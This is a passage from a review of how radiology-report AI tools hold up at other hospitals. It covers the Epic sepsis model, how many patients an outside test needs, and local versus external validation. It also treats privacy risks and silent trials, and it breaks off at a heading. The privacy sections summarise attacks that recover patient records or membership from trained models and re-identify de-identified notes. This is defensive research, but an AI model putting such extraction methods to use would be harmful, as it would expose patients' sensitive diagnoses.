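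Reviewers read 1,200 reports that the software had called positive and 1,200 that it had called negative. They disagreed with 38 of the positives and 11 of the negatives, which gives an accuracy of 98%. The paper also gives a sensitivity of 99.1%, but this overstates the sensitivity to expect in everyday use, because the software had called half of the sampled reports positive. In the study's two main periods, it called only about 10.7% of scans positive. At that rate, it would correctly flag about 104 clots per 1,000 scans and miss about eight, a sensitivity of about 93%. This is still a good result across 12 health systems, though in most reports it is clear whether the scan showed a clot.

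Results from Japan are similar. *Comparative performance of large language models in structuring head CT radiology reports* evaluates how well three commercial models identified bleeding and skull fractures in 3,949 reports from a multi-institution database. Each model was very accurate with all three prompt styles tested.

### Prediction outside the home system

Prediction models that use radiology reports have had fewer convincing tests at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues trained a lung cancer model on Boston records, and it was much less accurate in Xiamen than a model trained in Xiamen, but the change of language made this an unusually hard test.

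The most encouraging result comes from a clinical language model with seven billion parameters, built in 2026 from the records of 42,160 patients in one large health system. Its inputs include imaging reports, laboratory results, diagnosis codes and demographic details, with each patient's data organised around an imaging examination, such as a CT scan of the lung arteries. The model had an average AUROC of 0.84 across four tasks: predicting death within 90 days, intensive care admission within 30 days and readmission within 30 days, and recommending treatment. In three outside health systems, its results on eight prediction tasks were close to those in the original system.

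This is better evidence of transfer than a random split of one archive could provide. But the model's accuracy rose as the developers added more kinds of data, so the result does not show that the report text itself transferred. The AUROCs could also be similar even if the predicted risks were much too high at one of the outside systems.

In *Radiology-Report Semantic Modelling and Host-Response Laboratory Biomarkers for Multimodal Survival Prediction*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled lung cancer survival using radiology reports and laboratory data from 574 patients at hospitals in Shenzhen and Shenyang. They appear to have pooled patients from both hospitals before dividing them into 459 for training and 115 for testing. If so, both hospitals contributed to the training data, and the test cannot show how well the model would perform at another hospital.

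The model's C-index, a measure like the AUROC for survival times, was 0.849 in the test patients, compared with 0.846 for a random survival forest, a standard survival model. Only 42 of the test patients had died, so a difference of 0.003 is too small to show that either model is better. The final score gives the reports a weight of 0.18 and the clinical and laboratory data a weight of 0.82. Shi and colleagues call for a comparison of the model with and without the report text. They left out 283 people with less than a month of follow-up, who may have included some of the patients who died soonest.

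Medical AI models often perform worse on outside data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep learning studies in which most models did worse on an external dataset. In almost a quarter of the studies, performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known warning concerns a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to hospitals. The model estimates the risk of sepsis from data in the record other than radiology reports. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

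In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 admissions, in which its AUROC was only 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists its sensitivity as 33% and its PPV as 12%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of the admissions, so of every 1,000 patients, about 66 had sepsis. The model flagged about 22 of them and missed 44, and it also flagged about 160 patients who did not have sepsis.

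In the nine-hospital study that related the model's performance to hospital factors, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Wong and colleagues suggest that using antibiotics as an input contributed to the model's poor results. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this input could make the model look good at predicting what a doctor had already noticed.

Patel and colleagues also pooled outside tests of other Epic models.

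| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model kept its accuracy on average, with a pooled figure of 0.79, so prediction models can transfer well to other hospitals. Its results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, although some tests covered only COVID-19 patients. A hospital that knew only the pooled figure could easily have expected too much or too little of the model.

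Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In the study of four health systems by Wong and colleagues, the new model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran silently on the same patients. Positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for the new model and 7% to 14% for the old one.

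This is a clear improvement, but all four health systems tuned the new model before using it. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the better design and how much from local tuning, or how the model would perform at a hospital that skipped the tuning. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also differed between hospitals. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

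Even at one hospital, measured performance depends on whether researchers evaluate patients or individual scores. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies judge each patient only once, for example by their highest score. Wong and colleagues also assessed every score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours. At Michigan, AUROC was 0.82 per patient but 0.75 per score, and PPV was 13% per patient but only 2% per score. The per-score figures are closer to what a nurse responding to alerts experiences. The same problem could arise with a report-based tool if patients have many scans and developers count only the highest score.

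### Does extraction transfer better than prediction?

The results so far favour extraction, but they don't prove the general rule. The extraction studies mostly asked simple questions about what a report says, and the prediction studies used different tools, patients and measures. Both groups also include exceptions. Emory's 0.66 is a poor extraction result, and Epic's deterioration model transferred well on average. A decisive study would test extraction and prediction at the same hospitals, using the same reports.

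The closest available comparison comes from a single institution in San Diego. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the degree of narrowing in each coronary artery from heart CT reports. They compared the models' answers with those of radiologists who read the same reports, and with the results of later invasive angiograms, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries and take X-rays. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Agreement with the radiologists was almost perfect, at 0.96 to 0.97, but agreement with the angiograms was only 0.41 to 0.45.

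The team had both comparisons for 138 arteries. The CT report and the angiogram differed on whether the artery had a serious blockage in 42 of them, and the model had extracted the CT report correctly for 38 of those 42. Better extraction could therefore have fixed very few of the differences.

That comparison included only patients whose doctors sent them for an angiogram. Many were probably difficult cases, so the agreement might be higher among all patients. The angiogram also measured current disease, not a future outcome. Even so, the study shows why a hospital cannot use a good extraction score as evidence that a risk tool works. The model's uncertainty helped Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues identify extraction errors, but it added no significant information about which reports the angiogram would contradict.

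Extraction can also be expected to transfer better than prediction because its errors are easier to find and fix. A hospital can read a few hundred of its own reports, find the phrases the tool misreads and change the prompt. A prediction can fail because cancer is less common at the hospital or follow-up is slower, and nobody can see that in the text of the reports.

### What general-purpose models change

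Many of the extraction studies used general-purpose models not trained on the hospital's reports. This could help with transfer, because such models have not learned one hospital's local reporting habits. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Machine Learning Models in Identifying Follow-Up Recommendations* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 32 methods for finding recommendations for further tests, offers some support. A small network trained on the centre's own reports did best on the impression sections there, with an F1 of 0.979. GPT-4 with a suitable prompt did best on 2,000 chest X-ray reports from the public Boston collection, at 0.969. It also did best on 100 later CT reports from the home centre, at 0.973, although with so few reports the interval runs from 0.937 to 1.000.

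Even without a training step, developers make choices that depend on local data. Moassefi's team developed its prompt at Mayo, and Wang and colleagues chose their model by its results at the first Kunming hospital. Changing the model or the prompt can alter the results as much as changing the hospital, so a validation result applies only to the exact version the researchers tested.

The benefit is smaller for prediction. In its developers' internal tests, the model based on 42,160 patients scored 0.08 to 0.15 higher than language models without task-specific training when those models received well-organised data, and 0.20 to 0.30 higher when they received unorganised data. General medical knowledge was evidently not enough to match a model that had learned from real outcomes.

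A compromise is to use a general-purpose language model only to turn the record into numbers, then train a small predictor on those numbers. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*. According to *LLM embeddings match EHR foundation models*, a summary of their paper, the method matched a specialised health-record model on that model's home benchmark and did modestly better in an outside group of patients. The specialised model had a fixed vocabulary that covered the outside hospital's medical codes poorly, whereas a language model can read a description of any code. The language-model method required far more computation.

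General-purpose models can therefore reduce the part of the problem that comes from wording and coding. But they can't account for how often a nodule turns out to be cancer at a particular hospital, or how quickly its clinic investigates. If a model estimates a 20% risk from a report, someone still has to check that figure against that hospital's patient outcomes.

### How large an outside test must be

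The number of patients who have the outcome limits the precision of a validation study much more than the total number of patients. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 100 patients with the outcome, usually called events. The number of patients needed is then:

patients needed = events wanted ÷ outcome rate

If an outcome occurs in 1% of patients, a test needs 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 patients to include 100 events. For the hypothetical lung cancer tool, about 2,800 would be enough, because 3.6% of patients are diagnosed within a year.

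The table uses standard formulas to show how much precision this gives. It assumes a 1% outcome rate, a measured AUROC of 0.80 and as many events as the tool predicted (an observed-to-predicted ratio of 1).

| Events | Patients | 95% interval for AUROC | 95% interval for observed ÷ predicted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.65 to 1.55 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
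| 200 | 20,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.87 to 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

A test with 20 events cannot distinguish a mediocre tool from an excellent one. A test with 100 can detect a large loss of accuracy, but the tool's average prediction could still be wrong by about a fifth. Checking calibration at high predicted risks requires even more patients, because few patients have such scores. The invented tool's PPV of 27%, based on 100 flagged patients, has an interval of about 19% to 36%.

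Each hospital must also have enough events. A study of 10,000 patients across ten hospitals might have 100 events in total but only ten at each hospital, too few to tell whether the tool fails at one of them. Wong and colleagues had between 1,345 and 2,326 sepsis cases in each health system. Their AUROC intervals were only about 0.02 wide, so the difference between 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth was not due to chance.

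Extraction tests are quicker because researchers do not have to wait for an outcome and can choose reports that mention a rare finding. If they do, they need to adjust the results to the finding's normal frequency, as the pulmonary embolism study shows.

### External validation or recurring local validation?

Researchers disagree about what should follow from such uneven results. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), and at greater length in *All models are local* (2023), that recurring local validation should replace external validation. They object that researchers rarely study whether a model is useful once it is live, so external validation ends up as the last test before deployment. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes the alternative, in which each hospital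 tests the model on its own patients before using it and repeats the checks for as long as the model is in use.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give three reasons to expect performance to vary: patient populations differ, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. Success at one outside hospital therefore does not guarantee success at the next. But they draw a different conclusion from Youssef and colleagues. They want more and better validation studies of promising models to measure how much performance varies, as well as monitoring and updating. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 review, calls external validation essential for any tool intended for use beyond its original setting, but accepts that no tool is ever fully validated.

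The Epic sepsis model offers evidence for both local and external validation. Supporters of local validation can point out that Epic's results from three sites did not predict what happened at Michigan. Performance also varied within one network of nine hospitals, which suggests that testing at a few more sites would not have shown each buyer what to expect. Supporters of external validation can reply that independent pre-release testing at several hospitals would probably have revealed the weakness before hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Leaving each buyer to find the weakness puts patients at risk at every hospital that tests late or, as Wong and colleagues note is common, does not test at all.

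Once each hospital tunes its own copy, there is no longer a single model for outsiders to validate. Researchers can still validate the tuning procedure by applying it at several hospitals, testing each version on that hospital's later patients and reporting how much the results vary, much as Wong and colleagues did.

Small hospitals would find it hardest to rely on local validation alone. A hospital that finds nodules in 500 new patients a year, with a 3.6% cancer rate, would record about 18 cancers a year. It would need more than five years of patients to reach 100 cancers, plus another year to learn the last patients' outcomes. By then, the developers would probably have replaced the tool. If the hospital used the tool in the meantime, the scores would also have started to influence who received a diagnosis. Several similar hospitals could pool their results, but each would then be relying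 partly on an external test.

A middle position is that the tests a model needs depend on where it will be used. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that a hospital using a model only on its own patients may establish its accuracy with internal tests, then temporal or local tests, followed by a silent trial. Testing at other institutions becomes particularly important when developers want the model to work elsewhere. Mansmann and Ön (2025) want funders to focus on realistic validation strategies when they assess proposals for new prediction models, which would at least make developers plan for outside hospitals while they still have funding.

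This middle position fits the evidence best. A health system that builds a report-based tool for its own use has little need to test it in another state. If it sells the tool, buyers need results from several unrelated hospitals, each with enough events, so that they can see the worst result as well as the average. A buyer can check within weeks whether the tool correctly reads a few hundred of the buyer's own reports. Checking the predicted risks takes longer because outcomes have to accumulate, and a small hospital may have to rely on the outside results for years.

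## Privacy experiments and ways to test a model without moving the reports

Testing a tool at another hospital requires bringing the model and that hospital's reports together. Sending the model to the hospital avoids moving the reports, which would require de-identification or legal permission. But a model trained on identifiable reports may keep traces of them in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It may reproduce passages of text, or its outputs may show that a particular person's records were in the training data. That can be sensitive by itself. For example, if developers trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a person was in the data learns that the person has HIV.

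### What a trained model can reveal

A tool that outputs only a risk score cannot reproduce a patient's report, but it can still leak information about whether that report was in its training data. Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, showed this kind of leak with a model that classifies oncologists' notes. They deliberately overfitted the model to 100 notes, then trained a second, very simple model to predict, from the first model's outputs and the correct labels, whether a note was one of those 100. This is called membership inference. On 80 held-out notes, the second model's AUROC was 0.71 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.82).

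A model trained normally on thousands of notes would probably leak less. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek and Yun (2025) report limited but measurable leakage from a clinical question-answering model, in work they describe as preliminary. Developers also cannot assume that a model will not memorize names just because its task does not involve them. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines models trained for classification, extraction and follow-up planning, where identifiers appear only in the input. The main test gives the model the real text that precedes an identifier and checks whether the model outputs the identifier.

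Models that generate text are the greater privacy concern. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a small early language model, on the Boston hospital's MIMIC records and could not meaningfully recover patient information from it with simple probes. Later experiments used larger models and stronger prompts.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health that had not been de-identified. They then gave the model the beginning of each record and let it continue. Its 10,000 outputs contained 3,192 identifiers that matched the source records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to staff, since the paper's illustration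 is a doctor signing an imaging report.

When the model was prompted with 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of the record, 2.3% of its outputs matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row. This rose to 28.2% with 500 tokens. But before training on Yale records, the same model already scored 7.2% with the 500-token prompt, so some of the matches were predictable or repeated text rather than memorized patient information.

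In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) varied what the attacker knows, because an attacker who already has 500 tokens of someone's record has less left to learn. They trained a model on 378,035 identifiable notes from family practices, all from patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and asked it to write notes about particular patients.

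| What the attacker knows | Average share of output copied from the patient's notes | Average AUROC for six sensitive diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, occupation and similar public facts | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| Name, birth date, and the date, doctor and place of the last visit | not stated as a single figure | 0.74 |
| The same, plus the opening of the latest note | 85.6% | not stated as a single figure |

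The details in the middle row could appear in an appointment reminder. With these details, 95.9% of outputs contained at least one copied passage, and the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The average AUROC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data than for matched patients outside it, so the predictions were not based on age and sex alone. With only public facts, the AUROC did not differ between the two groups.

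These figures are close to a worst case. Ronaghi and colleagues trained on identifiable text for three full passes and skipped the later training that might make a model less likely to recite notes. They also calculated the AUROCs only from outputs that mentioned the diagnosis being tested. In the abortion and HIV tests, only about a third of outputs did so across all levels of attacker knowledge.

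Some copied text is not private. In the appointment-reminder test, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. Radiology reports are full of similar phrases, so a simple count of copied passages would exaggerate the harm. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) found no reliable reconstruction of individual patients from a model that continues a patient's health-record history, but it did find weak traces of random labels that the researchers had planted in the training data.

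Less training helps to some extent. In the Yale experiment, memorisation rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Stopping at the seventh pass kept the 30-token rate at 7.5%, compared with 11.6% after ten, but stopping early enough to avoid most memorisation would have reduced accuracy. Removing duplicated text may be a better trade-off. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient occurred in several of that patient's notes, probably because clinicians had copied them forward.

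### Tying de-identified notes back to patients

De-identifying the reports before training removes many of the details that a model could memorise, but someone may still be able to tell whose report it is. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paradox of De-identification* by running standard de-identification software on 222,949 clinical notes from NYU Langone. They then trained BERT to predict six facts about each patient or note: sex, borough, year, month, type of insurance, and whether the patient's area was rich or poor. They looked for patients in a database who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

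The model identified sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time and did better than chance on every other attribute. At the most successful setting, the chance of picking the right patient was 0.34%, or about one in 290. Guessing the most common value of every attribute gave a chance of at most 0.0091%, or about one in 11,000.

The attacker in this experiment had a database of the complete patient population and many notes with known answers to train on. An outsider would have neither, although a hospital employee might. But Jiang and colleagues point out that a real attacker could use social media to narrow the list of matches instead of choosing at random. Radiology reports usually contain less about a patient's life than clinical notes do, so their risk is probably lower, but the experiment did not measure that risk separately.

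News coverage makes re-identification easier. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Washington State hospital discharge data that contained no names or addresses. News stories were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

### Errors in automatic de-identification

Software also leaves some identifiers in place. Prakash, Attias and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training*, trained a detector on Stanford radiology reports and tested it on 1,023 reports from the University of Pennsylvania. The detector found 97.4% of the identifying tokens, but most of those were dates, which are easy to recognise. It found 58 of the 63 tokens in patients' names and about 195 of the 229 in hospital names.

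On Stanford's own test reports, the detector found only 79% of patient-name tokens. Because radiologists seldom name the patient in the text, it missed only about 22 tokens in roughly 38,000 reports, while the five misses at Pennsylvania came from just 1,023 reports. A hospital should therefore count missed names per thousand reports as well as the percentage of identifiers found.

Prakash and colleagues replace each identifier they detect with a realistic invented one, so a reader cannot easily tell a real name the software missed from the fakes. They report an F1 of 0.960 for their detector and 0.632 to 0.754 for services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. This comparison favours their detector because the test reports contained invented identifiers that their own software had inserted where it had already detected something. They used these reports to avoid sending real patient data to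 the companies.

The accuracy of de-identification tools can fall badly on another hospital's text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained detector that found 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Local terms account for some of the misses. Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models on 100 children's cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. The best model overall found 96.0% of identifiers, but 61 of its 211 misses were local terms, such as the hospital's initials and the names of its buildings. Naming those categories in the prompt recovered 48 of the 61.

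The models also removed 414 items that the human labellers had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed that all were real identifiers. Published error rates can therefore be too low or too high, because human labellers miss identifiers too.

### Sending the model to the other hospital

Neither the model nor the reports can safely be shared without restrictions, so the choice of testing method depends on which of them has to move.

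| Route | What leaves the developer's hospital | What leaves the testing hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Send the model | Code and weights | Summary results |
| Federated training | Repeated updates to the weights | Repeated updates to the weights |
| Public report collection | Nothing | De-identified reports, released once for many users |
| Student model | Code and the student's weights | Summary results |

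The simplest option is to send the tool and let the other hospital run it. If the tool is a prompt for a general-purpose model, the developer only has to send a script, as in the six-centre test presented at the RSNA meeting. Otherwise the developer can send a container, which bundles the model with all the software it needs. Hartsock and colleagues note that a hospital can install such a container behind its own firewall, and that a workstation with one graphics processor is enough for many radiology tools.

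*Automating the Management of Extraspinal Findings in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Spine Studies* (Ong, 2026) describes a test of a commercial model inside a Singapore hospital's secure environment. The review board waived consent, and staff de-identified 400 spine reports with software and manual checks before giving them to the model. No protected health information left the environment. The model found 400 of the 401 findings outside the spine. This shows that the arrangement is practical, but the team tested only extraction, and only at its own hospital.

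The testing hospital needs its own ethics approval or a decision that the work is quality improvement. The two hospitals also need a contract that limits who may use the weights and forbids attempts to extract patient data from them. HIPAA has no specific rule for model weights, so the developer's privacy office has to judge whether they contain patient information. Giving the weights to one named hospital under contract is much less risky than posting them online.

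Sending the model to the testing hospital does not change it, so this is the cleanest form of external validation, provided the hospital installs the tool correctly and can link its reports to outcomes.

### Federated training and evaluation

In federated training, several hospitals build one model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own reports and sends the updated weights to a central server. The server averages them, usually counting larger datasets more heavily, and returns the result for another round.

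The reports stay at each hospital, but the model updates that hospitals share are derived from them. Hartsock and colleagues describe attacks that infer sensitive details from such updates, along with three defences. Secure aggregation hides each hospital's contribution, differential privacy adds controlled noise, and homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with encrypted numbers. These defences can slow the computation or slightly reduce accuracy. Kehl and colleagues add that privacy rules may still be an obstacle, because the updates derive from private data. Each hospital therefore needs ethics approval and an agreement with the others on security, who controls the final model and what happens when a member leaves.

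According to Hartsock and colleagues, federated models can match or outperform models trained on pooled data. Their largest example is a project on six continents that outlines tumours on scans, so it is weak evidence for models that process report text.

A hospital that joins the training can no longer provide an external test, so a consortium must keep at least one hospital out of the training if it wants such a test.

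Federated evaluation is simpler. Each hospital runs the same finished model and sends back only counts of how many patients fell in each band of predicted risk and how many of them had the outcome. A coordinator can add up the counts to calculate sensitivity, PPV and calibration, and estimate the AUROC.

The coordinator should also keep each hospital's results separate. Suppose two hospitals report on patients with predicted risks between 15% and 25%. At the first, 50 of 200 develop cancer, and at the second, 10 of 100 do. The combined rate is 20%, so the tool looks well calibrated, but it underestimates risk at the first hospital (25%) and overestimates it at the second (10%). Very small counts need care, because a band with one patient can disclose that patient's outcome.

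### Public report collections

Developers can use a public collection such as MIMIC to test a private model on another hospital's reports without sharing the model. They only have to complete the repository's training course and sign its data use agreement. But such agreements often forbid sending the text to a commercial model on outside servers, so the developers may have to run everything locally.

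Many researchers instead train on MIMIC and test elsewhere, and accuracy can fall sharply. The system that Fan and colleagues built to draft chest X-ray reports scored an F1 of 0.483 for clinical findings on MIMIC, 0.202 on 4,168 public records from Indiana and 0.071 on the 22 examinations from Dalian, though 22 are too few for a reliable estimate. A competing system fell from 0.476 on MIMIC to 0.211 on the Indiana records, so the problem is not limited to one design. Both systems write text from images, which is harder to transfer than reading a finished report.

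Heavy use also makes a public collection a less reliable test. Li and colleagues prompted Me-LLaMA, a medical model whose training data included MIMIC, with short extracts from those records. About 15% of its outputs matched the original for at least 30 tokens, compared with 0.1% for the general model it was built from. The training data behind a tool built on such a model already includes the test reports, so a hospital should ask what the underlying model was trained on before relying on a MIMIC result.

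### A student model trained on public text

Kehl and colleagues found a way to share a model that had never been trained on private reports. They started with 37,274 imaging reports from 3,213 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. Staff had labelled each report for ten features, including whether cancer was present, whether it was getting worse and whether it had spread to particular organs.

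1. They trained a "teacher" model on 80% of the Dana-Farber patients.
2. They used the teacher to score 217,642 cancer-related imaging reports from MIMIC.
3. They trained a "student", starting from a general-purpose BERT model, to give the same scores from the MIMIC text.
4. They sent the student's weights and code to Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, which tested it on 24,472 of its own reports from 2,672 patients.

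The student's AUROC was above 0.90 for all ten features at both hospitals. At Dana-Farber, its best F1 scores were similar to the teacher's, so leaving out the private text reduced accuracy only slightly. The teacher's private training was still important, because a student trained on MIMIC reports labeled by the general-purpose Llama 3 70B did worse.

They also used the method to predict survival from single imaging reports. A second teacher reached a C-index of 0.76 at Dana-Farber, and its student matched that score both there and at Memorial Sloan Kettering. This is some of the best direct evidence that a prediction from radiology text can hold at another institution. However, both hospitals are large academic cancer centres, all the patients had cancer and had undergone tumour sequencing, and the C-index measures ranking, not calibration. Predictions of who will die soonest among people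 with known cancer may also transfer more easily than predictions of who will develop it.

The privacy evidence is weaker than the accuracy evidence. The team tried the membership attack on a student of the deliberately overfitted teacher, and the AUROC was 0.55 (0.43 to 0.66), close to chance. But that student had failed to learn and gave nearly the same output for every note, so it held no learned information for the attack to exploit. The stronger argument for the method's privacy is that a working student is trained only on public text and the teacher's scores. Kehl and colleagues warn that the risk could be greater if the teacher produced text instead of scores. They suggest combining several hospitals' teachers and adding noise to the scores for further protection.

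The public text also has to resemble the private text. The student model for imaging reports transferred somewhat better than a similar one for oncologists' notes, perhaps because MIMIC contains imaging reports, while the team had to use discharge summaries in place of oncologists' notes. A lung nodule tool would need enough public chest CT reports that describe nodules.

The review boards at both cancer centres approved the data collection. Hospitals that copy the method would also need access to the public collection and a contract for the student's weights. The outside test covers only the student, so if the first hospital keeps using the teacher for its own patients, it has only indirect evidence of how the teacher would perform elsewhere.

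### Limits on releasing trained models

MIMIC is open only to authorised researchers who accept its data use agreement, so developers need to check what that agreement allows before they post the weights of a student model trained on its reports.

For models trained on private hospital records, the decision to release rests largely with the institution, and practice varies. Li and colleagues released their code and the models trained on public datasets. Ronaghi and colleagues released code that others can use to audit their own models. But *Large language model trained on clinical oncology data predicts cancer progression* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on patient data from Memorial Sloan Kettering as open-source. The model reached an AUROC of 0.97 there for cancer progression on radiology impressions. Before releasing a model like that, a hospital should run the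 kinds of attack described above and publish the results with the weights, since it cannot recall the weights once others have copied them.

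## What silent running, live use and trials show

By the time developers extract a report from an archive, the radiologist has signed the final version and staff have filled in much of the missing information. A live tool has to use whatever is available when it runs, and its output can help a patient only if somebody acts on it.

Hospitals can test for these problems in three stages. In a silent trial, the tool runs but clinicians do not see its output. In monitored use, clinicians see the output and the hospital tracks what they do with it. In a comparative trial, clinicians receive the output for some patients but not for other, similar patients. Only this last stage can show whether the tool makes patients better off.

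### Silent trials

A silent trial can show whether reports arrive late or never, whether templates have changed since the training data were collected, and how many alerts clinicians would receive. Whether the trial needs research approval depends on its purpose and on the device rules described earlier.

In 2024, Northwestern Medicine, a health system based in Chicago, tested software that drafts X-ray reports and uses the drafts to flag unexpected cases of pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*). The flagging system ran silently from February 5 to April 24 on 97,651 X-ray examinations and raised 78 flags, about one a day. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the team's definition of urgent and unexpected, a sensitivity of 73% (95% interval roughly 56% to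 85%).

Six of the flags led to calls to the clinical team but turned out not to meet the definition, because the patient's location and earlier scan readings had reached the record late. A retrospective test would probably have missed this fault, since both items would have been in the archive by then.

In the silent run, flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient with a large pneumothorax went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Silent running is uncomfortable in such cases because the tool may detect a danger while nobody who could act on the flag is allowed to see it. Before a silent run starts, a hospital should decide whether someone outside the treating team will check the most urgent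 flags.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC or PPV, but far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition at the time. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes an international project, CANAIRI, that is writing some. The project's leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap.

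When the outcome is slow to appear, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier event that correlates with it. For the invented lung cancer tool, this could be a referral for biopsy within three months. However, referrals partly depend on what the radiologist recommended, so this measure favours a tool that repeats the radiologist's advice.

### NYUTron's live test

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, tested NYUTron, a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, on live discharges from NYU Langone Health in New York. The team trained it first on 7.25 million clinical notes, including radiology reports, from four hospitals, and then on discharge notes labelled with the outcome. In use, it reads only the discharge note, so it is similar to a risk tool that reads radiology reports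 but is not an example of one.

The team tested the model on three sets of patients:

| Test | Period | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out notes | January 2011 to May 2021 | 0.841 |
| Later notes | June to December 2021 | 0.802 |
| Live discharges | January to April 2022 | 0.787 |

Most of the fall in accuracy came between the random test and the test on later notes. Temporal validation on stored data therefore predicted live accuracy fairly well, but the random test overestimated it.

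The live run covered 29,286 discharges, of which 3,271 (11.2%) were followed by a readmission. NYUTron flagged 82% of those, with a PPV of 20.6%. That works out to about 13,000 flags in four months, or more than 100 a day. It flagged about 45% of all discharges, which is more patients than most hospitals could give extra care.

Many of the correct flags were also of little use. Six physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that the model had predicted and judged 27 preventable. Given the PPV, only about one flag in 18 identified a readmission that better care could have prevented. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of flags but could make this problem worse. The model gave planned readmissions an average risk of 82% and unplanned ones 32%, perhaps because discharge notes often mention a planned return. A high threshold would keep the patients the hospital already expected back and lose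 many of the others.

The trial had no comparison group and did not test any change in care. The team recorded readmissions and deaths to check the predictions, so the results cannot show whether using the model would prevent either. NVIDIA, the chip company that helped build NYUTron, later reported that the system had processed more than 50,000 discharges and was emailing its predictions to physicians. The planned next step was a clinical trial of interventions based on those predictions.

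The group has since built a successor, a family of models called Lang1, trained on a mixture of NYU Langone records and internet text. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on five tasks, including readmission, using 668,331 notes. On four of the five, models with no training for the task had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.72. After task-specific training, a Lang1 model with one billion parameters beat general-purpose models up to 70 times its size that had received the same training. It also transferred to an outside health system. In a talk on the same work, Jiang (2025) reported that Lang1 held up better as the notes became more recent. These results make it more likely that Lang1 is a better model, but they come from stored notes and do not replace the randomised trials that the 2023 paper called for.

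### Follow-up alerts at Northwestern and Parkland

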